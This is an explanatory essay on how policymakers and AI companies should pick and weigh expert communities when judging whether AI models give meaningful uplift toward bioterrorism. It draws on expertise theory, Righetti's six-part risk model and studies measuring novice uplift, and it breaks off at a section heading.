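# Which expert communities should judge AI safety claims that span several fields

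## Why one field cannot judge some AI safety claims

One of the most serious claims about an AI model is that it gives meaningful uplift to someone trying to cause an epidemic. Uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as textbooks and search engines. The claim depends on facts from virology, computer science and the study of political violence, and experts in one of these fields seldom know the others.

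A virologist can tell whether a model's answers about viruses are correct and which stages of the work beginners fail at. She can also judge how far a stage depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. She is not trained to predict how the same model will perform for a different user or with other software attached. An AI evaluator, who designs and runs tests of what models can do, knows how much a score changes with the wording of the questions, but usually cannot say whether a high score on written questions carries over to a wet lab, where people handle living or chemical material. A terrorism scholar studies who attempts mass killing, what money and skill they have, and why their plots fail. That research is relevant to whether anyone exists whom the model would help, but the scholar may be unable to tell a correct laboratory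 instruction from a wrong one.

The claim is true only if the model supplies something its users lack, the users can act on it, and at least one of them intends to cause harm. A single field can therefore sometimes refute the claim by showing that one of these conditions fails, but no field can establish it alone. The word "meaningful" adds a different kind of difficulty, because no science determines how large an increase in the chance of an epidemic people should tolerate.

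AI companies and governments still have to rule on such claims. Companies do so under their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and name the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches one. Governments do so when they decide whether to require tests, restrict a release or spend money on biological defence. The executive or minister who signs the decision usually belongs to none of the fields concerned, and works to a deadline that researchers in those fields do not have.

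### Kinds of expertise

An expert community is a group of specialists, such as virologists or terrorism scholars, who share training, methods and standards of evidence. Membership comes in degrees. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans gave the usual vocabulary for this in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is the ability to do original work in a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to do its work. A science journalist who has spent ten years among virologists may have interactional expertise, and so may the manager of a biosecurity programme who has never run an experiment. The idea was contentious enough that Collins and Evans returned to its origins in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) to restate what they meant.

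Neither kind of expertise follows from a job title. In 2002, Collins and Evans re-examined the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl fallout, government scientists needed the farmers' knowledge of their hills and flocks but did not ask for it. Collins and Evans's theory sometimes supports including more people in a technical decision and sometimes fewer. On the epidemic claim, it would support including an experienced laboratory technician, who may know better than a professor where novices go wrong, and giving no technical weight to the opinion of a famous scientist from an unrelated field.

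The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne coined the term "epistemic trespassing" for judging a question outside one's own field of competence. The standard example is the famous scientist. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) opens with Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then told the public that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than a university department. An expert in a field has enough relevant evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer those questions responsibly. Experts can meet this standard and still be wrong, as Isaac Newton was about a good deal of physics, so a disagreement between two experts does not show that one is a fraud.

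Ballantyne is mainly concerned with a less obvious kind of trespass than Pauling's. It arises over what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. A specialist who answers such a question using only one field's resources is trespassing, even if that field is their own. The epidemic claim raises a question of this type, so a virologist who says flatly that a model does or does not give meaningful uplift is trespassing, as is an evaluator who says so based on a test score.

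Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer and finds that each is seldom available. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which an outsider is badly placed to know. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive, but then it is odd that informed people still disagree. This defence is stronger for someone who denies the epidemic claim than for someone who asserts it, because showing that one condition fails is enough to refute the claim. The third is that the trespasser's skills transfer, but psychology experiments have mostly found that skills transfer poorly between dissimilar settings. In a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg, historians and school pupils interpreted conflicting documents about a battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other places and periods,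 and then the pupils. If that pattern holds, a specialist in bacteria should do better than a layperson on a question about viruses, but worse than a virologist.

Trespassers often don't notice that they are trespassing, because they lack the knowledge that would show them the gap. This is one reason *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) asks for an account of the fault that also covers people who never acknowledge it. A disclaimer is a weak remedy. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that a witness in court can still be trespassing even if he adds that he is not speaking as an expert. Ballantyne does allow conditional statements. A virologist stays within her field when she says that uplift would be large if the model can teach a certain skill, and leaves others to find out whether it can.

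### How a non-expert can choose between experts

A minister who hears two specialists contradict each other faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set it out for a layperson who cannot acquire the expertise in time and has no opinions on the subject that he would trust. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that such a person might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
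- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the rivals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- past track records.

In *Expertise and public policy*, a guide from Australia's Parliamentary Library, Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) offer policymakers five questions that follow the list closely. They call the skill of answering these questions social expertise, which helps people decide whom to believe when they cannot judge the claims directly.

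Arguments are the most obvious source of evidence about which expert to trust, but they can mislead. A technical argument rests largely on premises that a layperson cannot check, which Goldman calls esoteric. The layperson can still observe whether one expert keeps answering objections that the other leaves unanswered, and Goldman thought this a fair, though fallible, sign of superior knowledge. But Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that a well-prepared advocate will pass this test whether or not he knows the subject, and will usually outperform a real expert who has never learned to debate.

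Goldman's treatment of agreement is the most exact part of his paper. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a claim. The weight of that fact is a ratio: the chance that X would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the agreement multiplies the ratio by

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false).

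Suppose person X would accept a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. X's acceptance is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it should move a listener from even odds to 80% confidence. If person Y is equally reliable and accepts the claim independently, their joint acceptance is sixteen times as likely if the claim is true, and the listener should be about 94% confident. But if Y would follow X nine times in ten whether the claim was true or false, Y's agreement adds no evidence. The listener should stay at 80%, even if a hundred more people like Y agree.

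Members of an expert community share teachers, journals and assumptions about what counts as evidence, so their opinions are not independent. Fifty virologists who agree about uplift provide much less evidence than fifty independent opinions would, especially on the parts of the claim that lie outside virology, where they may be repeating the same guess. Levy adds that laypeople cannot easily work out how much to discount such agreement. Scientists have to rely on one another to do science, and telling healthy reliance from herding requires knowledge of the particular field.

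Credentials have a similar limit. On Goldman's account, they show that established members of a field found the candidate competent in its methods, so they give little evidence of whether those methods suit the question. Interests are easier for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline, because every colleague the layperson consults will then confirm it. Researchers may overstate their evidence to outsiders when they compete for funds. An AI company gains from a finding that its model is safe to sell, and a biosecurity institute may gain from a finding that the threat is grave.

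Goldman thought track records were potentially the best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Anyone can check an eclipse prediction when the day comes, even if only astronomers could have made it. The epidemic claim can't be checked this way, or at least no one should wait until it can, but researchers can score communities on smaller questions that resolve sooner.

Goldman's set-up leaves out a further difficulty, because his two experts dispute a question within one domain. A virologist and a terrorism scholar who disagree about uplift may each have sound arguments, the support of colleagues, good credentials and a good track record in their own subject, but each is a layperson in the other's. The minister then has to decide which community's support, credentials and track records to count.

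### When the choice of community settles the answer

A survey of earth scientists shows how much the choice of experts can matter. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, invited 10,257 of them to take part and published the results in January 2009. Of the 3,146 who replied (just under 31%), 82% said they thought human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing mean global temperatures, but the rate varied widely by specialism.

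| Group | Answered yes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists who publish mainly on climate change | 75 of 77 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Meteorologists | 23 of 36 | 64% | 48–78% |
| Economic geologists | 48 of 103 | 47% | 37–56% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts using the standard Wilson method, and they account only for chance, not for any difference between those who replied and those who did not. The sample has only 36 meteorologists, so their figure is imprecise and not clearly different from the economic geologists'. The gap between either group and the climate scientists is far too large to be due to chance. A government that had asked a panel of economic geologists would have found them evenly split, whereas the climate scientists would have been nearly unanimous.

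The overall figure of 82% mostly reflects the mix of specialisms in a directory of geoscience departments, since only about 5% of the respondents were climate scientists and 15.5% were geochemists. Press accounts also blurred the categories. Mongabay's *97% of climatologists say global warming is occurring and caused by humans* (2009) attributed the 47% to petroleum geologists, although the survey's category was economic geology, which also covers metal ores and other minerals. Doran told reporters that the petroleum geologists' response was "not too surprising" and the meteorologists' "very interesting".

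Doran and Zimmerman limited their top group to respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Seventy-nine people qualified, roughly half of those who called themselves climate scientists. The rule is sensible because the question concerns climate over many decades, which these people study, whereas most meteorologists work on the weather of the coming days. But preferring them for this reason assumes that the answer lies in long-term processes in the atmosphere and oceans. Someone who believed it lies in the geological record would have chosen a different group and reported a different consensus.

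Any appeal to the relevant experts is circular, because choosing the community requires already having a view of what the answer depends on. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test in American courts admitted scientific testimony only if its basis had won general acceptance "in the particular field in which it belongs", so a judge had to name the field before assessing acceptance within it. Similarly, an official judging the epidemic claim takes a position on uplift when choosing whom to consult. An official who thinks attackers mainly lack information will ask AI evaluators and virologists. One who thinks they mainly lack laboratory skill will ask people who train laboratory staff, and one who thinks hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic will ask terrorism scholars.

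In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann grants that laypeople cannot use agreement among experts until they know who the experts are. To solve this problem, he proposes that they start from membership of the scientific community and then follow the consensus within it. He tests the idea on a 2019 German dispute over nitrogen oxides from diesel engines. On a television talk show, a chest physician who had written a sceptical paper signed by 113 others debated an epidemiologist who held that the gases harm old and ill people even at low levels. Both were professors, and the physician was the better talker. Grundmann says that viewers should have trusted the epidemiologist, because he did research on the subject and most researchers agreed with him, while the physician ran a hospital and had never studied nitrogen oxides.

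That verdict seems right, and it was easy to reach because one man had done the relevant research and the other had not. In a dispute over uplift, the virologist, the evaluator and the terrorism scholar may all be active researchers, each supported by a consensus on a different part of the claim. All three qualify under Grundmann's rule, which gives no way to choose whose consensus to follow. Levy's pessimism is more convincing here. He holds that tests like Goldman's only extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones, and so fail people who started with the wrong sources.

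Companies and governments, however, are better placed than the layperson in these arguments. Goldman's novice has to remain a novice, but an institution can hire people with interactional expertise in several fields, and it can choose communities by what they study before it hears what they conclude. Ballantyne advises experts either to gain competence in the other field or to limit their confident answers to narrower questions that their own field can settle. He suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, so he adds that nobody should do it alone. A colleague from the other field can test an answer before anyone relies on it. Following this advice for the epidemic claim means dividing it into questions that are each narrow enough for one community to answer. Whoever writes the list of questions still decides what the answer depends on, but a written list at least lets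 a virologist or a terrorism scholar object that something is missing.

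## Splitting a claim into questions and matching each to a field

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) divides the epidemic claim into six narrower questions. Luca Righetti, who works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, limited the report to one scenario. In it, an individual or a group of up to five people makes and releases a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and at least 10,000 people die within three years. The scenario excludes state weapons programmes, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, so he suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

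Each question builds on the answer to the one before. Righetti starts with the number of people who have the education and money to try. He multiplies it by the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles, and the share who would try in a given year. The result is the expected number of attacks a year. He multiplies that by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic to get the annual probability of an epidemic, then by the likely deaths to get an annual death toll. He does this separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else, and combines the results.

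| Component question | Community with the most evidence | What it observes directly | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people have the education and money to try? | Education and labour statisticians | Degrees awarded, household wealth | Skill gained without a degree |
| What share could make a known virus in a working laboratory? | Wet-lab virologists | Students and colleagues learning under supervision | People who work alone or give up |
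| What share of those would overcome practical obstacles and avoid arrest? | Law enforcement and intelligence agencies | Plots that somebody noticed | Plots that nobody noticed |
| What share would try in a given year? | Terrorism scholars, intelligence agencies | Past attacks, known plots, extremist writings | Unpublished cases, and motives that a new tool might create |
| Would a released virus cause an epidemic? | Epidemiologists, with virologists | Natural outbreaks, laboratory studies of spread | How an attacker would choose a virus |
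| How many people would die? | Epidemiologists | Death tolls of past epidemics | Whether a deliberate outbreak would resemble them |

Righetti rates the public evidence high on the number of people and the death toll, medium on practical obstacles, and low on the other three questions.

### What each community can observe

Official statistics are a fairly good source for the question about numbers. American universities award about 2,600 doctorates in laboratory biology and 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti scales these figures up to the world's working-age population and leaves out people who could not afford the equipment. He estimates that this leaves roughly 150,000 people with such doctorates, 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others. But a degree is only a proxy for skill. An experienced laboratory technician without one would count among the 200 million, whom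 he assumes to be the least able.

Virologists have watched many students attempt laboratory work, but the experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about how hard it is, partly because of their differing views on tacit knowledge. Some thought even a person with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their own specialism. Others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. Righetti settled on success rates of 20% (5–50%) for people with doctorates and 1% (0.1–4%) for STEM graduates. The ranges in brackets, here and below, are 90% credible intervals, meaning he thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside them.

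Laboratory success also depends on how long an attacker would keep trying, which virologists do not study. Righetti used terrorist case studies and a survey of 46 biosecurity specialists and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. He estimated that of the people who put in at least a month of work, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The median respondent put a STEM graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. By the respondents' own estimates of persistence, people who keep going for at least six months would account for 85% of the successes. Most attackers would have stopped by then, so Righetti concludes that an AI model would have a large effect only if it made novices much faster within the first three to six months.

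The practical obstacles include obtaining restricted materials, setting up a working laboratory and avoiding arrest. One database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons contains 48 by individuals seeking biological agents, of which 10 succeeded. That 21% rate may be too high, because compilers hear about successes more often than failures, or too low, because the people in the database may have sought things that were harder to get than ordinary laboratory equipment. Righetti also reasons that anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter. His table gives success rates of 65% (40–100%) for people with doctorates and 26% (10–70%) for everyone else, although he says in the accompanying text that he raised the novices' figure to 50%.

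Terrorism scholars have very few cases for estimating how many people would pursue biological agents. Righetti cites 13 recorded instances between 1993 and 2024, and about two STEM graduates in some thirty years who might have switched to an epidemic virus if they could have made one. Public records may omit most attempts. They list about eight American incidents this century involving ricin, a poison, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year have such intentions. Government agencies may know of unpublicised cases. He settled on 0.3 attempts a year per million people with doctorates and 0.03 per million STEM graduates, and the top of each range is a hundred times the bottom.

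Epidemiologists know how natural outbreaks spread, but whether an attack would cause an epidemic depends on three questions. Righetti puts the chance that any known design could cause an epidemic at 40%, a question mainly for virologists. He gives a 50% chance that the attacker would pick such a design and an 80% chance that the virus would then spread. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20% (10–40%). When the survey asked whether a suitable design exists, the answers fell into two clusters, and he gave them little weight.

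Records of epidemics since 1600 provide much better evidence on deaths, but the average depends heavily on a few extreme cases. Most of the estimates Righetti compares lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, and they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. He uses 2.5 million (0.1–10 million).

### Where AI evaluators enter

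None of the six questions is about an AI model. An evaluator measures how much a model changes the answer to one of them, so someone must first estimate the answer without the model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then choose indicators, such as test scores, and ask experts how much a given score would change each parameter.

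That last step needs people who understand both the test and the attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons, people who work in biodefence, and biosecurity experts who can translate test scores into real-world uplift. Tests often measure that uplift only indirectly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical virus, using either an AI model called Beam or another called Kimi K3. A written plan shows little about success in a wet lab, and comparing two AI models does not measure uplift over textbooks and search engines. The developers treated the result as one input among several and concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but the trial is weak support for that conclusion because it had a small sample with a large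 outlier.

Righetti considers a hypothetical result that is closer to the parameter. He supposes that a randomised trial finds that an AI model raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can complete a virology task within three months, and that the model also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The table shows how he changes the central estimates in response, assuming no added safeguards.

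| Parameter | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

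The trial would supply only one of these changes, the rise from 1% to 11% among STEM graduates. Multiplying the central values gives an annual probability of an epidemic of about 0.15% without the AI model. Adding only the trial result raises it to nearly 0.5%. Righetti also assumes that the model would help people with doctorates and people without degrees, which raises it to about 0.7%. He then assumes that better odds of success would double the share of less trained people who try, which raises it to 1.1%. The trial result accounts for about a third of the total increase. The assumption about willingness to try accounts for more. It concerns motives, which neither evaluators nor virologists study.

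The figures for practical obstacles do not change, even though the scenario includes better attack plans. Righetti reasons that the AI model would help people at this stage but would also bring less able people to it, and that the two effects roughly cancel.

### The estimates and their reviewers

Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) gave their own estimates in March and April 2025. The table shows their median answers, with the medians of their low and high estimates in brackets.

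| Source of estimate | Epidemic in a year, without AI model | With AI model | Deaths a year, without AI model | With AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Six experts only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

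Anyone reproducing Righetti's totals has to work out what the practical-obstacles parameter means. In his summary tables he labels it the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but in his detailed table he presents almost the same numbers as success rates. Treating them as success rates gives about 98,000 people who could carry out the work, close to his printed total of 89,000, while treating them as the share stopped gives about 230,000. The second reading is wrong, but the mistake is easy to miss because it hardly changes the probability of an epidemic, which comes out at 0.17% instead of 0.15%. However, it reduces the share of expected attacks attributed to people with biology doctorates from about three-quarters to less than two-fifths.

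Even with the right definition, multiplying the central values does not give the printed death toll. A probability of 0.15% times 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, almost twice the printed 2,000. Righetti calculated his totals by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each parameter from its range and multiplies the values together, many thousands of times. The 2,000 is the median result. The 2.5 million behaves like an average, which a few very deadly epidemics pull upwards, and multiplying averages does not give a median. An "expected" death toll usually means the average across all simulations. If the results are as skewed as the printed range suggests, that average would be about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without any help from AI.

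In the experts' row, the estimated probability of an epidemic triples, but the estimated death toll rises only from 5,000 to 7,000. This oddity has a similar cause. Righetti took the median answer to each question separately, so the figures in a row may come from different people and may not be consistent.

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's own, but this is weaker support than it looks. He sent them a draft with his estimates and reasoning, advised them to spend about five hours on the task, and let them revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. By Goldman's measure, agreement counts for less from people who have just read the argument than from people who reached the same view independently. Righetti acknowledges the risk of anchoring the reviewers, which he accepted to get better-informed answers. The medians also hide considerable disagreement, with one reviewer's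 entire range lying above another's on several parameters.

Each reviewer was also asked about all six parameters. The reviewers included a specialist in unconventional weapons, a biostatistician, a biochemist who works in homeland security and a molecular biologist who builds AI systems for science. Righetti lists none of them as a practising virologist or an intelligence officer. Most of the answers on laboratory success therefore come from people outside the community with the most direct evidence, and the medians weight all reviewers equally on every question.

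History offers only a loose check on any of these estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that panels on hacking can consult decades of incident records, whereas panels on biological risk have to reason about attacks that have not happened. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks still sets an upper bound, but the bound is high. If the annual probability were 1.4%, the top of Righetti's range without AI, the chance of thirty years without an epidemic would still be about 66%. At the bottom of his range it would be over 99%, so thirty years without an epidemic would do little to show which end of the range is closer to the truth.

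### Which question matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows how far the result moves when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Righetti did this for STEM graduates, starting from his no-AI estimate of 2,000 deaths a year. When he raised their laboratory success rate to 10%, the toll stayed below 10,000. When he instead raised the share who would make an attempt, setting it at one per million, the toll stayed below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000. A virologist who considered only the laboratory, or a terrorism scholar who considered only motives, would miss most of that increase.

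Another approach is to compare how uncertain the inputs are. For people with biology doctorates, the top of Righetti's range for the share who would try is 100 times the bottom. The ratio is ten for both the number of people and laboratory success, four for the chance of an epidemic, and 2.5 for practical obstacles. If these inputs vary independently, a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale attributes about 60% of the uncertainty in the probability of an epidemic to the share who would try, and about 15% to laboratory success. Based on his simulations, Righetti also names willingness to try among people with biology doctorates as a main source of uncertainty in his results, along with the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic.

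On this evidence, terrorism scholars and intelligence agencies matter most to an official who wants to know how likely an attack is. An AI company deciding about a new model needs to know how much the model would change that likelihood. Righetti keeps the number of people, the practical obstacles, the chance of an epidemic and the death toll the same with and without the AI model. These inputs affect the size of the risk but have little effect on the ratio of the risk with the model to the risk without it. The ratio depends mainly on laboratory success, which virologists and evaluators can study together, and on whether easier success would tempt more people to try.

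It also matters whether more research would narrow the range. Righetti expects that willingness to try will be among the hardest parameters to estimate, although government agencies with private information may do better. Trials can reduce the uncertainty about laboratory success. A company with money for one study would therefore probably learn more from virologists and evaluators, even though willingness to try is more uncertain. A government could start by asking its own intelligence agencies.

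*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 specialists, says that sensitivity analysis can also serve as a check on quality. If the result barely moves when an input changes a lot, an error in that input matters less. If the inputs keep the same order of importance whichever experts supply the numbers, the calculation is at least internally coherent, though it may still be wrong. The check cannot reveal the importance of a question that nobody put on the list. An overconfident community will also supply too narrow a range, which makes its question look less important than it is.

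### Where the division breaks down

A chain of six numbers describes one kind of attack at one time, but attackers and defenders respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since most current risk models assume a likely path of attack and a fixed set of defences. An attacker who finds one route too hard may choose a different weapon, and the probability in Righetti's scenario then falls without an equal fall in the danger to the public. Police who have studied how plotters change plans could say how often this happens, but none of the six questions covers it. The calculation could include such responses, but it would then have more parameters and more uncertainty. Workshop participants generally preferred to revise the estimates when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model. They also expected the field to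 need several risk models built on different assumptions, so that differences between the results would show which assumptions matter.

The parameters also depend on one another. Six parameters form 15 pairs that could be related, and ten would form 45. Most current risk models treat the parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, people who expect to succeed are more likely to try, and specialists may think of biological weapons more readily than others. Righetti mentions Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001. He accounts for this link by assuming a higher rate of attempts among people with doctorates, but he chose how much higher by judgement.

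Dependent probabilities can be multiplied as long as each question takes the earlier answers into account. Otherwise, the right community can answer a question accurately and still put the wrong number into the calculation. The police, for example, should estimate what share of people who can already make a virus would be stopped, but almost all their experience is of plotters in general. Righetti used a survey question about whether any STEM graduate could get past one of the practical obstacles. It didn't specify that the graduate could do the laboratory work, so he treated the answers as a lower bound.

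Other questions have no expert community. Nobody has studied how long a lone attacker would persist with a virus, because there are almost no cases. Righetti had to use bomb plots instead and, as a check, data on how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. Predicting which virus an attacker would choose involves both virology and the psychology of extremists. There is no track record yet for judging whether a helpful AI model would create new attackers. The list therefore still contains Ballantyne's hybridized questions, which it was supposed to remove. Dividing it further makes each question more specialised but adds more links between questions, and specialists have the least evidence about those links.

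For this reason, the specialists on a panel need to work with someone who understands the whole chain of events. Workshop participants found that narrow technical expertise and broader contextual understanding "do not always reside in the same place". They thought that meaningful estimates required people with both deep knowledge of a field and enough understanding of AI development, and that such people were rare. These views come from practitioners' experience rather than an experiment. Jackson and colleagues describe the participants as coming from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance, and don't mention virologists or terrorism scholars.

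Righetti's report offers a little evidence for the same view. Several experts and superforecasters who read an early draft pointed out that laboratory success and practical success were probably correlated, and he adjusted his estimates. They could see the problem because they saw the whole chain, whereas a virologist given only the laboratory question would have had no reason to raise it. Interactional expertise in each field should be enough for the person overseeing the chain to notice when a specialist has answered a slightly different question from the one the calculation needs, and to reword the question and send it back.

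## How different fields measure biological uplift

Researchers have tried four ways of measuring how much AI models improve people's chances of success in the laboratory. They have tested the models on questions, compared novices answering questions with and without a model, asked specialists to grade written plans, and had novices work in a wet lab. The results look inconsistent. In one trial published in 2026, novices with AI models answered more than three times as many biology questions correctly as novices without them. In another trial published that year, novices with models were no more likely than those without to finish the laboratory work.

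### Questions written by virologists

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, two American non-profits, published in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the test, describes 322 multiple-choice questions that 57 virologists helped to develop. The questions concern practical laboratory problems, many of which the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the writers tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the total as 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and Beam's developers used only the other 107. Scores that different companies publish may therefore cover different questions.

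The test's makers set a human baseline by giving virologists questions from their own sub-fields, excluding any that each virologist had written or reviewed. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that they averaged 22.1%, while the leading model scored 43.8%. That model was OpenAI's o3, released the same month. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists in their own specialties.

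Virologists can average 22% on the test and still judge most individual statements correctly, because each question lists four to ten statements and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies every true one. If a question has six statements and a person's judgements of them are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get about 22% of questions right, and someone who does so 87% of the time will get about 43%. On single statements, o3's lead over the virologists may have been closer to nine percentage points than to twenty-two.

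AI Frontiers' commentators call VCT scores a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability and conclude that public models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They argue that skills once limited to a few hundred virologists from leading programmes could now reach hundreds of millions of people. Test scores alone are not enough to support that conclusion, because virologists wrote the questions in technical language and supplied the relevant facts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The VCT is good evidence of what a model could tell a virologist, but much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with the answer.

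Later tests are closer to daily laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents (models that use tools and work through several steps) on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The agents see the evidence available at the time and choose what to do next. *LabBench* grades each choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of autumn 2026, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge needed to choose it.

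In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on raw experimental data. OpenAI reasoned that benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Like the VCT, both new sets test a model working alone, so neither measures uplift.

### Novices answering questions with a model

AI evaluators can include users by giving people the same kinds of question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The researchers, mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests models, used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another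 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each under a single condition. The longest task allowed 13 hours. The models included o3 and competing mid-2025 models from Google and Anthropic.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The interval, and apparently the 4.16, refers to odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The effect is large on either measure.

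On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while virologists had scored 22.2%. The comparison with virologists favors the novices, who could spend up to 90 minutes on a question, three times the virologists' maximum, and the virologists had no AI model. Nobody measured how virologists would score with one. Even so, the experts outscored the assisted novices on a set of questions about general molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%.

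Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices with models, so the novices must often have failed to get a good answer or rejected one. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

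Novices did no better with models on a long virology design task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. They had also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. But if their explanation is right, a model adds less for someone who already has a good source, and a trial's estimate of uplift depends on the comparison group's resources.

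The trial's main weakness is its small number of participants. The same ten people supplied all the answers on six of the eight sets, usually with two people answering each question. Some participants had experience of testing AI models and may have got more out of them than a typical novice would. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", but nobody in the trial had to handle a sample. They call the effect in wet labs an urgent open question.

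### Plans that specialists grade

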